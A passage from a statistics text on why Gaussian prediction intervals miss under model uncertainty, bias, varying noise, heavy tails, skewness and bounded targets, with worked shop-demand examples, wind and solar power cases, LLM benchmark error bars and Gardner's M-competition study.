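The formula also leaves out uncertainty about the choice of model, which can matter more. Chatfield describes two models that fitted one series about equally well but gave intervals of very different widths, because one assumed that the series returns to a fixed level and the other did not. He also recounts a study by David Draper of ten econometric models that used data up to 1980 to forecast the oil price in 1990. None of their intervals contained the actual price. Draper estimated that the variance calculated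 under the selected model was only about 20% of the total predictive variance. If that is right, the full standard deviation was 2.2 times the one calculated under that model, and a 95% interval based on the smaller figure would have covered about 62% of outcomes even with normal errors.

### Rolling errors and a biased centre

Forecasters can measure their method's errors on data not used to fit it, instead of relying on the formula. Lee and Scholtes (2013) describe a rolling procedure in *Empirical Prediction Intervals Revisited*. The forecaster fits the model to a fixed-length window of past observations, forecasts a later value, records the error, then moves the window forward one period and repeats. With 120 weeks of sales and a 60-week window, the shop gets 60 errors for forecasts one week ahead and 56 for forecasts five weeks ahead. These errors include the effects of noise, estimated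 parameters and a wrong model, so the forecaster does not have to separate them.

The average of these errors, actual minus forecast, also estimates the bias. Lee and Scholtes add it to the forecast and take the standard deviation around it:

(forecast + mean past error) ± k × (standard deviation of past errors)

In the earlier example, the shop forecasts 100 but demand averages 110. A long record of errors will have a mean and a standard deviation of about 10 each, so the formula gives the corrected interval, 110 ± 19.6. If the forecaster instead leaves the centre at 100 and uses the root mean square error, √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, the interval is 100 ± 27.7, which is 41% wider.

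Recentring can add error because the mean of m past errors is uncertain. If the errors are independent, the correction removes the squared bias from the mean squared error but adds σ²/m, so it helps only if the bias is larger than σ/√m. For the shop, that threshold is 3.2 units with ten past errors and 1.4 with fifty. The bias must also persist. A forecast that is ten units too high every winter and ten too low every summer has a mean error of zero, so recentring over the whole year does nothing.

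Lee and Scholtes found the rolling method fairly robust up to ten steps ahead with more than 120 observations, both in simulations and in a study of exchange rates. Shorter series leave few errors to estimate from, and errors from overlapping multi-step forecasts are correlated, so they contain less information than the same number of independent errors. The method also assumes that future errors will resemble past ones. According to Lee and Scholtes, its main limitation is that the interval reflects average uncertainty and doesn't respond to current conditions.

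### When the noise varies between cases

As with the town-centre and seaside shops, a single standard deviation s for every case gives too much coverage in some cases and too little in others. With normal errors and the right centre, coverage in a case whose true standard deviation is σ(x) is

2Φ(1.96 · s/σ(x)) − 1

Suppose demand at the seaside shop has a standard deviation of 5 in dry weeks and 13.2 in stormy weeks, and both are equally common. The pooled variance is about (25 + 175)/2 = 100, so s is 10. The 95% interval then covers 99.99% of dry weeks and 86% of stormy ones. Average coverage is 93%, because a mixture of narrow and wide normal distributions has heavier tails than a single normal. More data would only make the estimate of the pooled standard deviation more precise.

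Weekly or monthly forecasts often show this pattern. In *Empirical prediction intervals applied to short term mortality forecasts and excess deaths*, 95% intervals from a standard model for counts covered 93% of outcomes over the whole year, but 85% from December to February and 99% from September to November. The low winter coverage could mean that deaths are harder to forecast in winter or that the winter forecasts were biased.

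The simplest remedy is to estimate a separate standard deviation for each kind of case, but this leaves fewer data for each estimate. With forty past observations in a single group, the multiplier is 2.05. Splitting them into four groups of ten raises it to 2.37. If the groups have equal noise, the split makes the intervals about 16% wider for no benefit.

Machine-learning models can instead predict a variance for each case. A neural network can have two outputs, a mean m(x) and a variance v(x), and training then minimises the average of

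½ ln v(x) + (y − m(x))²/(2v(x))

The first term penalises a variance that is too large, and the second penalises one that is too small for the error. For a single case, the best v(x) is the squared error. If the network has overfitted its training data, its errors on that data are too small, so the predicted variances will be too small as well. A single network's predicted variance also leaves out the uncertainty in the fitted weights, and it can be arbitrary for cases unlike any in the training data.

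An ensemble accounts for uncertainty in the weights by training several networks from different starting points or on different samples. If five networks predict 96, 98, 100, 102 and 104, the variance of their predictions is 8. This measures how much the predicted means differ and leaves out the noise in individual outcomes. If each network also predicts a noise variance of 100, the total variance is 108 and the standard deviation is 10.4. A 95% interval based only on the variance of 8 would be 100 ± 5.5, and if 10.4 is correct it would cover about 40% of outcomes. An ensemble also misses any error that all its members share.

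A Gaussian process assumes that the unknown function's values at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution, with values at nearby points strongly correlated. Its predictive variance grows with distance from the data, much as leverage does in regression. However, the standard version adds the same noise variance everywhere. If the noise actually varies, the intervals are too narrow where it is high and too wide where it is low, as in the seaside shop example. Software also commonly fits the noise level and the correlation distance to the data, then ignores the uncertainty in those estimates.

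Forecasters can check any of these variances against cases they kept out of the fitting. If the standardised errors on those cases average zero but have a standard deviation of 1.3, multiplying every stated standard deviation by 1.3 corrects the overall scale. This rescaling doesn't change the relative widths of the intervals, so if a model gives dry and stormy weeks the same variance, its intervals will still cover too many dry weeks and too few stormy ones.

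## Heavy-tailed errors: which coverage levels fail

Heavy-tailed errors distort some coverage levels much more than others, even when the stated mean and standard deviation are right. A 68% interval usually contains more than 68% of outcomes, a 95% interval contains about 95%, and a 99.9% interval can miss several times as often as the intended 0.1%.

### A t distribution with a standard deviation of 1

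In the small-sample correction, the sample size determined the degrees of freedom, ν, of Student's t distribution. When the errors themselves follow a t distribution, ν instead measures how heavy their tails are, and more data don't change it. A shop with fifty years of sales records would know the standard deviation of its errors almost exactly but would still occasionally see an enormous error.

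The height of the t curve is proportional to (1 + t²/ν)^(−(ν+1)/2). Far from the centre, it falls like a power of t, much more slowly than the normal curve, which falls like e^(−t²/2). A smaller ν gives heavier tails, and as ν grows the curve approaches the normal.

A t variable has variance ν/(ν − 2), which is larger than 1, so comparing it directly with a standard normal would mix a difference in scale with a difference in shape. Multiplying the t variable by √((ν − 2)/ν) gives it a standard deviation of 1, so only the shape differs. An error of k standard deviations then corresponds to t = k√(ν/(ν − 2)) in an ordinary t table. Pernot (2024) uses the same rescaling to simulate prediction errors in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*.

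### Coverage with five degrees of freedom

For whole-number ν, a series of cosines gives the exact probabilities. Brophy (1987), in *Efficient estimation of probabilities in the t distribution*, traces it to Student's original 1908 paper. The online note *student approx* quotes the handbook version for the area of one tail. Doubling that area and subtracting it from 1 gives, for ν = 5,

P(|T| ≤ t) = (2/π)[θ + sin θ (cos θ + ⅔cos³θ)], where θ = arctan(t/√5)

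With the rescaling, t = k√(5/3), so t/√5 = k/√3. At one standard deviation, θ is 30 degrees (0.5236 radians), with sine 0.5 and cosine 0.8660. The bracket is 0.5236 + 0.5 × (0.8660 + 0.4330) = 1.1731, and multiplying by 2/π gives a coverage of 0.747, compared with 0.683 for a normal distribution.

At k = 1.96, θ is 0.8471 radians, the bracket is 1.4883 and the coverage is 94.7%. At k = 3, θ is 1.0472 radians (60 degrees), the bracket is 1.0472 + 0.8660 × (0.5 + 0.0833) = 1.5524 and the coverage is 98.8%. The table adds the other common levels, and its last column gives the multiplier that would achieve the stated coverage.

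| Stated coverage | Normal k | Actual coverage, ν = 5 | Misses relative to the stated rate | Correct multiplier, ν = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.674 | 57.6% | 0.85 times | 0.56 |
| 68.27% | 1 | 74.7% | 0.80 times | 0.86 |
| 80% | 1.282 | 84.1% | 0.79 times | 1.14 |
| 90% | 1.645 | 91.3% | 0.87 times | 1.56 |
| 95% | 1.960 | 94.7% | 1.05 times | 1.99 |
| 99% | 2.576 | 97.9% | 2.1 times | 3.12 |
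| 99.73% | 3 | 98.8% | 4.3 times | 4.27 |
| 99.9% | 3.291 | 99.2% | 8 times | 5.32 |
| 99.99994% | 5 | 99.87% | 2,300 times | 24.7 |

At coverage levels up to 90%, the normal intervals are too wide. A shop that publishes 100 ± 10 as its 68% range could publish 100 ± 8.6 instead. From 99% upwards, the normal intervals are too narrow, and the shortfall grows quickly. The shop's interval of 100 ± 48.9, meant to miss one week in a million, would miss about once every 680 weeks, or 13 years.

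With ν = 5, each standard deviation added to both sides of the interval removes a smaller share of the remaining misses than the one before, unlike under the normal curve. Widening the interval from two standard deviations to three on each side makes misses 4.2 times rarer, from three to four 3.3 times, and from four to five only 2.7 times. For large k, the miss rate falls roughly as 1/k⁵, so doubling the width divides it by about 32. To match the normal curve's miss rate at five standard deviations, the interval would have to extend nearly 25 standard deviations on each side.

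### Why the 95% interval barely changes

Because the two curves have the same variance, neither can have more misses than the other at every width. The variance of a standardised error Z equals

∫₀^∞ 2k · P(|Z| > k) dk

so it is a weighted total of the miss rates at all possible widths. If heavy tails raise the miss rate at large k, they must lower it at smaller k to keep the total at 1. Somewhere in between, the two miss rates are equal.

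With ν = 5, the t curve is 23% higher than the normal curve at the centre. It stays higher out to 0.69 standard deviations, is lower from there to 2.55, and is higher again beyond that. Small and very large errors are therefore more common than under the normal curve, and medium-sized errors are rarer. As the interval widens from zero, its coverage rises above the normal figure, by as much as 7.6 percentage points at 0.69 standard deviations. The gap then shrinks to zero at 1.89, and coverage is 1.1 points below the normal figure at 2.55.

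The crossing lies near two standard deviations for other values of ν as well. When ν is large, the critical value in a t table exceeds the normal k by about (k³ + k)/(4ν). Rescaling to unit variance takes off about k/ν. The net change in the multiplier is

(k³ − 3k)/(4ν)

which is zero at k = √3, or 1.73. At k = 1.96 the change is only 0.41/ν, against 6.4/ν at the 99.9% level. With ν = 20, the approximation puts the correct 95% multiplier at 1.98.

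The approximation breaks down for very heavy tails, but the exact multiplier still changes little. Pernot's *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty* (2024) puts it between 1.85 and 2 for all ν of at least 3, with the maximum near ν = 6.7. (At ν = 3, a t table gives 1.84.) Using 1.96 for all these ν therefore misstates the interval's width by at most about 6%. Pernot warns that the result doesn't carry over to intervals of one or three standard deviations.

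| Degrees of freedom ν | Within 1 standard deviation | Within 1.96 | Within 3 | Beyond 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 68.3% | 95.0% | 99.73% | 0.00006% |
| 10 | 71.0% | 94.7% | 99.3% | 0.023% |
| 5 | 74.7% | 94.7% | 98.8% | 0.13% |
| 4 | 77.0% | 95.0% | 98.7% | 0.21% |
| 3 | 81.8% | 95.7% | 98.6% | 0.32% |
| 2.1 | 95.9% | 99.0% | 99.6% | 0.15% |

Because actual coverage is nearly constant at the 95% level, that level is useful for checking a forecast's scale but poorly suited to checking its shape. With ν = 5, the 95% interval covers 94.7% of outcomes, and an analyst would need about 30,000 forecasts before that gap amounted to two standard errors. At the 68.3% level, where actual coverage is 74.7%, about 200 forecasts are enough. Years of good performance at the 95% level therefore tell a forecaster very little about the 99.9% interval.

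The coincidence also depends on including the extreme errors when computing the standard deviation. Suppose an analyst deletes every error beyond three standard deviations as a fluke. With ν = 5, this removes only 1.2% of the errors but cuts the standard deviation by 10%, and the 95% interval then covers 92.9% of outcomes. Measures of spread that ignore the extremes, such as the interquartile range, have a similar effect when the analyst converts them to a standard deviation with the normal formula.

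### When the standard deviation is unstable or infinite

All these figures use the true standard deviation. Heavy tails make it harder to estimate, because a few large errors account for much of the variance. With ν = 5, errors beyond three standard deviations make up 1.2% of cases but contribute 20% of the variance. Under the normal curve, they contribute 3%. Errors beyond five standard deviations contribute 6% of the variance when ν = 5, but seven out of eight samples of 100 errors contain none. Most samples therefore give a standard deviation that is too low, and the few with a huge error give one that is much too high.

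Suppose the shop has 99 weeks of sales whose squared deviations from their mean add up to 9,900, and in the hundredth week it sells 100 units more than that mean. That week adds another 9,900 to the sum, so it accounts for half of the estimated variance. The standard deviation rises from 10 to 14.1, and the 95% interval widens from ±19.6 to ±27.7. If such weeks occur once in a hundred, the wider interval is right on average, but another shop with the same customers and no such week in its records would publish the narrower one.

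The fourth moment of the errors, the average of their fourth powers, determines how much the sample variance s² varies. For normal errors and 100 observations, s² has a standard error of 14% of the true variance. For ν = 5 it is 28%, so the shop would need four times as many weeks to estimate its variance equally well. A moment of order r exists only when r is below ν, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Student distribution*. At ν = 4 or below, the fourth moment is infinite and s² has no finite standard error. If ν is above 2, s² still converges to the true variance, but slowly and with sudden jumps.

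The usual methods for estimating the uncertainty in s² fail too. Pernot simulated datasets of 5,000 errors each, for which the correct mean squared standardised error was 1, and computed 95% intervals for that mean with the bootstrap, which resamples the data. The intervals became unreliable once ν fell below 6. At ν = 2.1 they contained the correct value only about 65% of the time, because resampling can't produce errors larger than those already in the data.

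When ν is 2 or below, the variance is infinite, so an interval of plus or minus k sample standard deviations doesn't settle to a fixed width as the sample grows. At ν = 1, the Cauchy distribution, the sample standard deviation typically grows with the square root of the number of observations, so a record a hundred times longer gives an interval ten times wider. Coverage approaches 100%, but only because the interval becomes too wide to be useful.

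The last row of the table above shows the start of this behaviour. With ν = 2.1 the variance is finite, but most of it comes from rare, huge errors, so nearly all other errors lie within one standard deviation. Errors beyond three standard deviations are less common than with ν = 5, although the tails are heavier. *Outliers and The Ostensibly Heavy Tails* (2018) argues from a different family of distributions that heavier tails need not mean more errors beyond five standard deviations. A forecaster who estimates the standard deviation from a sample of ordinary size would rarely see the 99% coverage in that row, because such a sample seldom contains the huge errors that make the true standard deviation so large.

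### Heavy tails from normal errors of varying size

Pooling normal errors with different variances produces heavy tails, as it did for the seaside shop's dry and stormy weeks. Statisticians call the pooled distribution a scale mixture.

Suppose that in 19 weeks out of 20 the shop's demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 8. In the remaining week, a festival closes the road outside, which sometimes brings crowds and sometimes keeps regular customers away, so the mean is still 100 but the standard deviation is 28. The pooled variance is 0.95 × 64 + 0.05 × 784 = 100, so the pooled standard deviation is 10, as before.

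The chance of a large error in the pooled record is the weighted average of the chances in the two kinds of week. Yan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Two-Component Gaussian Mixture Reduction for Linear Error Propagation*, use the general form of this sum, which for the shop is

P(|error| > x) = 0.95 · erfc(x/(8√2)) + 0.05 · erfc(x/(28√2))

| Interval | Misses in ordinary weeks | Misses in festival weeks | Misses in all weeks | Normal curve, standard deviation 10 |
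|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ± 10 | 21.1% | 72.1% | 23.7% | 31.7% |
| 100 ± 19.6 | 1.4% | 48.4% | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| 100 ± 30 | 0.02% | 28.4% | 1.4% | 0.27% |
| 100 ± 50 | almost 0 | 7.4% | 0.37% | 0.00006% |

As with the t distribution, the intervals miss too rarely at one standard deviation, about as often as they should at 1.96, and far too often at three and five. Festival weeks cause 64% of the misses at 1.96 standard deviations and 99% at three.

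A mixture over a continuous range of variances is exactly a t distribution when the variance follows an inverse-gamma distribution, meaning that 1/variance follows a gamma distribution (a skewed curve on the positive numbers). For ν = 5 and an overall standard deviation of 10, a typical week would have a standard deviation of 8.3. The weekly standard deviation would lie between 5.2 and 16.2 in nine weeks out of ten and exceed 23 in one week out of a hundred.

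The t distribution applies to both the small-sample correction and the mixture because in each the forecaster divides a normal error by a number that is sometimes much too small. In the small-sample correction, the errors have a fixed standard deviation and the estimate s varies from sample to sample, whereas in the mixture the stated standard deviation is fixed and the true one varies from case to case. More data can remove the problem only in the small-sample case.

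### What case-by-case variances can remove

If the shop knows the festival dates, it can use a standard deviation of 8 in ordinary weeks and 28 in festival weeks, which gives 95% intervals of ±15.7 and ±54.9. The heavy tail came from using one standard deviation for both kinds of week. When each error is divided by the standard deviation for its own kind of week, the results all follow the standard normal curve, so the normal k is right at every coverage level in both kinds of week. The intervals are also 10% narrower on average than a uniform ±19.6.

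The alternative is to inflate a single standard deviation until the normal curve covers the tail. For its 99.9% interval to contain 99.9% of weeks, the shop would have to raise its stated standard deviation from 10 to 19.8. Its 95% interval would then be ±38.8, about twice as wide as before, and would cover 99.2% of weeks.

Satellite navigation has this problem at extreme coverage levels. A receiver used for safety-critical positioning reports a protection level, a bound that the position error should exceed only with a very small, specified probability. As Yan and colleagues explain, engineers often widen a single normal distribution until it covers the observed tail, which can make the bound needlessly wide. A mixture fits both the centre and the tail, but it requires much more computation when many errors are added together. If twelve independent errors each have three possible variances,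 their sum has up to 531,441 combinations. After each addition, Yan and colleagues replace the growing mixture with a mixture of two normal components, chosen so that it never understates the chance of a large error. In synthetic tests with twelve inputs, this cut the computing time from 167 to about 9 milliseconds but made the bounds somewhat wider.

If the stated variances are only partly right, much of the heavy tail remains. Suppose the shop learns of half the festivals in advance and can't tell the others from ordinary weeks. The weeks it believes to be ordinary then have a standard deviation of 9.1, and errors beyond five stated standard deviations occur in 0.26% of all weeks. That is down from 0.37% but still more than 4,000 times the rate under a normal distribution.

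The variance of financial returns changes over time, and calm and turbulent periods tend to cluster. *International Financial Markets Through 150 Years* (2025) corrected returns for this with a GARCH(1,1) model, which predicts each period's variance from the previous period's variance and squared return. The corrected returns had lighter tails than the raw ones, but still heavy. Pernot likewise found that dividing machine-learning errors by their case-by-case uncertainties usually lightened the tails without making the errors normal. The remaining heavy tails may come partly from badly predicted variances and partly from shocks that are heavy-tailed even when the variance is right. Better variance forecasts can fix only the first problem, so the forecaster still needs a critical value from a non-Gaussian distribution to handle the second.

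## Skewed and bounded targets: misses on one side

The heavy-tailed distributions above were symmetric, so an interval with the right centre missed equally often on each side. Many quantities that can't fall below zero, such as delays, costs and rainfall, are skewed, with a long tail on the high side. A Gaussian interval for such a quantity can contain almost exactly 95% of outcomes while nearly every miss lies above it.

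### An exponential and a lognormal example

Suppose the shop's supplier delivers one day late on average, and the delay follows an exponential distribution. Its density is highest at zero and falls from there, and the probability of a delay longer than x days is e^(−x). The standard deviation is also one day, so the 95% Gaussian interval is 1 ± 1.96, or −0.96 to 2.96 days.

The lower limit is negative, so no delay can fall below it. Delays exceed the upper limit with probability e^(−2.96), or 5.2%. Coverage is therefore 94.8%, but delays of more than 2.96 days occur about once in 19 deliveries, while the shop expects them once in 40. For only 2.5% of delays to exceed the upper limit, it would have to be 3.69 days.

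A lognormal variable has a normally distributed logarithm. If the logarithm has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the variable has mean 1.65 and standard deviation 2.16, and the 95% Gaussian interval runs from −2.59 to 5.89. Coverage is 96.2%, and again every miss lies above the interval. The true 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles are e^(−1.96) and e^(1.96), or 0.14 and 7.10.

Neither distribution produces any misses on the low side at the coverage levels below, so the last two columns give all the misses.

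| Stated coverage | Intended misses above | Exponential: misses above | Lognormal: misses above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68.27% | 15.9% | 13.5% | 9.1% |
| 80% | 10% | 10.2% | 6.9% |
| 90% | 5% | 7.1% | 5.0% |
| 95% | 2.5% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| 99.9% | 0.05% | 1.4% | 1.5% |

An analyst who counts only total misses would find nothing wrong at the 95% level, so some tests count misses in each tail separately. The error harms anyone who acts on a single limit. A shop that stocks enough to last through a 2.96-day delay runs out twice as often as planned. The same applies to a hospital that sets bed capacity by the upper limit for admissions, or an engineer who builds a flood barrier to the upper limit for water level.

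### Why the total hardly changes

An interval can miss mostly on one side even when both its limits are possible values. Suppose weekly demand is lognormal with mean 100, and its logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.25. Demand then has a standard deviation of 25.4, and the 95% Gaussian interval is 50.2 to 149.8 units. Demand exceeds the upper limit in 4.1% of weeks and falls below the lower one in 0.4%, so coverage is 95.5%.

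The usual measure of skewness is the average cube of the standardised errors, γ. It is 0 for a normal distribution, 0.78 for this demand and 2 for the exponential. When γ is small, both of the true limits lie above the Gaussian ones by about

γ(k² − 1)/6

standard deviations, which is 0.47γ at k = 1.96. The correct interval has nearly the same width as the Gaussian one but sits higher. Because the normal curve is equally high at −1.96 and 1.96, the Gaussian interval gains about as much coverage at the bottom as it loses at the top. With γ = 0.5, the formula puts about 3.9% of outcomes above the interval and 1.1% below.

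The forecast of the mean is right, even though the misses fall mostly on one side. Moving it up to balance them would make it biased. The necessary shift also depends on the coverage level, growing from close to zero at k = 1 to 1.33γ at k = 3. The solution is to set the two limits separately or to find a scale on which the errors are symmetric.

### Building the interval on a logarithmic scale

Chatfield notes that skewness is especially common in annual economic series that can't be negative and grow steadily, so percentage changes matter more than absolute ones. Taking logarithms of such series often makes the errors more symmetric.

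For the shop, the logarithm of demand has mean 4.574 and standard deviation 0.25. The 95% interval on this scale is 4.574 ± 0.490, or 4.084 to 5.064. Raising e to these powers gives 59.4 to 158.2 units. Demand lies within these limits exactly when its logarithm lies within the original ones, so the transformed interval keeps its 95% probability, with 2.5% on each side. The upper limit is 1.63 times the centre and the lower limit is the centre divided by 1.63, so the interval extends further above the centre than below it.

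That centre is e^4.574, or 96.9 units, which is the median of demand, not the mean. If the logarithm has mean m and standard deviation s, the median is e^m and the mean is e^(m + s²/2), which is 100 here. Chatfield points out that this makes the transformed point forecast biased and that forecasters rarely correct the bias. The gap is small for one week, but a shop that adds up 52 weekly medians will budget for 5,040 units when it should expect 5,200. The gap also grows with s, and at s = 1 the median is 39% below the mean.

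Transforming the limits back also magnifies errors in the standard deviation. In the lognormal example, if the true log standard deviation were 1.1 instead of 1, the correct upper limit would be 8.64 instead of 7.10, or 22% higher.

### Other transformations and their failures

The logarithm can overcorrect. George Box and David Cox proposed a family of transformations in 1964 that lets the analyst choose the strength:

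(y^λ − 1)/λ, or ln y when λ = 0

A value of λ = 1 leaves the shape unchanged, λ = ½ amounts to taking a square root, and smaller values pull in the upper tail more. Analysts usually choose the λ that makes the transformed data, or the residuals of a model fitted to them, look closest to normal.

The supplier's delays show why the choice matters. The first three intervals below each use the exact mean and standard deviation on that interval's scale.

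| 95% interval for the delay | Limits (days) | Misses below | Misses above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, no transformation | −0.96 to 2.96 | 0% | 5.2% |
| Gaussian on the cube root (λ = ⅓) | 0.02 to 3.58 | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Gaussian on the logarithm (λ = 0) | 0.05 to 6.94 | 4.4% | 0.1% |
| True 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles | 0.03 to 3.69 | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The logarithm of an exponential variable has a long tail on the low side, so the misses move from the top of the interval to the bottom. The upper limit is almost twice as high as it should be. Total misses are 4.5% with either transformation, so you again can't tell from the total which one is better.

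For some data, no transformation works well. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so a shop with some weeks of no sales can't take logs of its weekly sales directly. Adding 1 to every value avoids the problem, but the interval then depends on an arbitrary constant. No transformation can spread out a spike of identical values, because it gives them all the same new value.

A forecaster can also skip the transformation and take the limits from past errors. Chatfield describes an early study of the number of business telephone lines in service, in which forecast errors resembled a skewed gamma distribution. The forecasters used the percentage points of the observed errors as the limits and got promising results. Asymmetric conformal intervals develop the same idea.

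### Equal-tailed and shortest intervals

A coverage level alone doesn't determine an interval. *Continuous and Distribution-free Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting* (Wen, Pinson and colleagues, 2022) explains that a 95% interval can start at any quantile below 5% and end 95 percentage points higher. Forecasters usually choose the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles, which give an equal-tailed interval. They can also choose the shortest interval, which for a distribution with one peak contains the values with the highest density.

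The shortest and equal-tailed intervals are the same for a normal distribution but differ for a skewed one. The shortest 95% interval for the supplier's delay runs from 0 to 3.00 days, while the equal-tailed one runs from 0.03 to 3.69. For the lognormal example, the shortest interval is 0.03 to 5.19, which is 26% narrower than the equal-tailed interval of 0.14 to 7.10.

The shortest interval suits someone who wants to search or monitor as small a range as possible. It is a poor choice for setting stock, because delays exceed its upper limit of 3.00 days 5% of the time. The Gaussian interval for the delay ends at 2.96 days, so it covers nearly the same possible values as the shortest interval. Its total coverage is therefore good, but delays exceed its upper limit too often.

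An equal-tailed interval stays equal-tailed under an increasing transformation, because its ends are quantiles and the transformation maps them to the corresponding quantiles on the new scale. However, the shortest interval on the log scale is generally not the shortest once converted to the original units.

### Distributions with two peaks

Suppose a large customer orders in half of all weeks, and the shop can't tell in advance which. Weekly demand is normal with a standard deviation of 5, around a mean of 120 when the customer orders and 80 otherwise. Overall, the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 20.6, so the 95% Gaussian interval is 59.6 to 140.4. It covers demand in 99.998% of weeks, but demand is within 10 units of the forecast mean of 100 in only 2.3% of them.

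The equal-tailed interval, 71.8 to 128.2, covers 95% of weeks but includes a middle stretch where almost none fall. Two separate ranges, 70.2–89.8 and 110.2–129.8, give the same coverage with a combined width of 39.2 units instead of 56.4. The manager can also see from them that finding out about the order would settle most of the uncertainty. Chatfield notes that nonlinear forecasting models can produce two-peaked distributions, and prefers the term "forecast region" when several separate ranges make more sense than one.

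### Wind and solar power

A wind farm's output has a lower and an upper limit. Turbines produce nothing in very light wind, their output climbs steeply as the wind strengthens, and above a certain wind speed it stays at the rated power. If a forecast is near either limit, a symmetric interval around it can include physically impossible values.

Ali, Sufyan and colleagues (2026), in *A robust multi-location evaluation of a machine learning framework*, built 95% intervals for wind power from the standard deviation of their model's residuals and found 93% coverage. Most of the outputs in their data are close to zero, so many of the lower limits may well be negative. We can't tell from the published figures, because the mean interval width, 35.61, has no stated unit. *An enhanced CNN with ResNet50 and LSTM deep learning forecasting model* describes what appears to be the same public data with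 power scaled from 0 to 1, and a width of 35.61 is impossible on that scale. Ali and colleagues don't report how many misses were above the interval and how many were below.

In *Hybrid computational intelligence framework for accurate wind power forecasting*, Alkhrissat, Abed and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on a dataset of the same name, also scaled from 0 to 1. The models' root mean square test errors ranged from 0.034 to 0.074. With the largest error, a Gaussian interval would extend 0.145 on each side, so every forecast below 0.145 would have a negative lower limit. The median output was 0.150, so if the forecasts were spread roughly like the outputs, nearly half the intervals would include impossible negative values. With the most accurate model, only forecasts below 0.066 would have a negative lower limit.

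Part of that problem comes from the scale of the errors rather than the shape of their distribution. *SOPF-Based Adaptive Droop Control for Hybrid AC--HVDC Grids Under Offshore Wind Uncertainty* (2026) explains that forecast errors are typically small near zero and near rated power, where output barely responds to wind speed, and much larger on the steep part of the power curve between them. A single standard deviation is therefore too large near the limits and too small in the middle.

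The same paper replaces the normal distribution with a beta distribution, which lies entirely between 0 and 1, and lets its variance depend on the forecast. Suppose the forecast is 90% of capacity and the errors follow a beta distribution with a standard deviation of 9%. The 95% Gaussian interval is 72% to 108%, while the equal-tailed beta interval is 67% to 99.7%. A grid operator who counts on at least 72% will get less than that 5.4% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%.

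Cutting the Gaussian interval off at 100% removes impossible values but doesn't change its coverage, because no outcome can lie above 100%. The lower limit is still too high.

The logit transformation, ln(y/(1 − y)), maps the range from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line, so limits calculated on that scale always fall between 0 and 1 when converted back. *Adaptive Generalized Logit-Normal Distributions for Wind Power Short-Term Forecasting* (2020) found that a generalised version improved point forecasts only slightly over Gaussian approaches but did substantially better than the other benchmarks on intervals and full distributions. The paper warns that the upper bound can change over time, for example when turbines under repair keep a farm from reaching its usual maximum. Wen and colleagues instead use neural networks to learn the transformation from data, because the shape of the distribution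 varies a lot with the predicted weather.

The logit is infinite at 0 and 1, and a wind farm's output, as a fraction of its rated power, can be exactly 0 or 1. *Weibull-Stationary Stochastic Differential Equations for Conditional Long-Horizon Wind Power Forecasting* (2026) notes that the probability of output at rated power equals the probability that the wind is at or above the rated speed. All three of its models underestimated the probability of output near rated power by 2.1 to 2.2 percentage points.

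A censored normal distribution can represent such spikes. It moves all the probability below zero to zero, and all that above capacity to capacity. With a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 10% before censoring, it gives a 16% chance of no output. *Post-processing of ensemble photovoltaic power forecasts with distributional and quantile regression methods* (2025) uses this distribution for solar power. It also lists other common choices in weather forecasting: the normal for temperature, a truncated normal or lognormal for wind speed, and skewed distributions censored at zero for rainfall.

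Keeping an interval within the target's bounds doesn't guarantee better coverage. *Predictive Uncertainty in Short-Term PV Forecasting under Missing Data* (2026) compared normal and gamma intervals for the next hour's solar output, using the same mean and variance for both. The normal intervals were better calibrated, even though they could include negative output, which the gamma distribution rules out.

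### Benchmark scores near 0 or 1

Test scores are bounded too. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, examine the error bars that researchers put on the accuracy of language models (CLT stands for the central limit theorem). These are confidence intervals for a model's underlying accuracy, not prediction intervals for its next result, but the normal approximation fails in a similar way. For a score of θ on N questions, the usual 95% interval is

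θ ± 1.96 √(θ(1 − θ)/N)

A model that answers 19 of 20 questions correctly gets an interval from 85% to 105%. A model that answers all 20 gets an interval of zero width, as if its accuracy were certainly 100%. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in results from a real 20-question benchmark.

The misses are also one-sided. A model with a true accuracy of 95% has a 36% chance of answering all 20 questions correctly, which produces a zero-width interval at 100% that misses the true accuracy. Overall, the interval covers the true accuracy only 64% of the time, and over 99% of the misses lie entirely above it. Larger tests reduce the problem slowly. In simulations with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1, Bowyer and colleagues found that nominal 95% intervals covered the true accuracy 92.5% of the time with 100 questions.

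They recommend two replacements for a single model's score. The Wilson interval calculates the standard error from each candidate accuracy instead of from the observed score. It gives 76% to 99% for 19 correct answers out of 20, and 84% to 100% for a perfect score. The other is a Bayesian interval that treats all accuracies as equally likely before the test. After a perfect score, its equal-tailed version runs from 83.9% to 99.9%, so it excludes 100%, the most probable value. The shortest version runs from 86.7% to 100%.

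Student's t doesn't solve this problem. When Bowyer and colleagues used it to compare two models on small tests, coverage improved, but some intervals for the difference in accuracy were more than 100 percentage points wide.

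## How often Gaussian intervals have missed in forecasting

With the right centre and scale, nominal 95% intervals still covered roughly 95% of outcomes under the heavy-tailed and skewed errors above. Intervals for real forecasts have often had much lower coverage. In large tests on business and economic series, nominal 95% intervals contained only about 80% of later values, mostly because the standard deviations were too small or the forecasts were off-centre. Normal intervals have done much better where forecasters measured the standard deviation from the errors of genuine past forecasts.

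### Gardner's test on the M-competition series

The M-competition, which Spyros Makridakis and colleagues published in 1982, compared forecasting methods on 1,001 series, mostly from business and economics. Gardner (1988), in *A Simple Method of Computing Prediction Intervals for Time Series Forecasts*, used the same data to test intervals. He held back the last 6 values of each annual series, 8 of each quarterly series and 18 of each monthly series. He fitted a form of exponential smoothing to the rest and forecast all the held-back values from a single starting point.

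Gardner estimated a standard deviation for each horizon by running the fitted model through the data used to fit it. The first pass gave the errors of forecasts one step ahead, the second gave the errors two steps ahead, and so on, without re-estimating the model. This method doesn't need a theoretical formula for how errors grow with the horizon, but the standard deviations still measure errors on the data used to fit the model.

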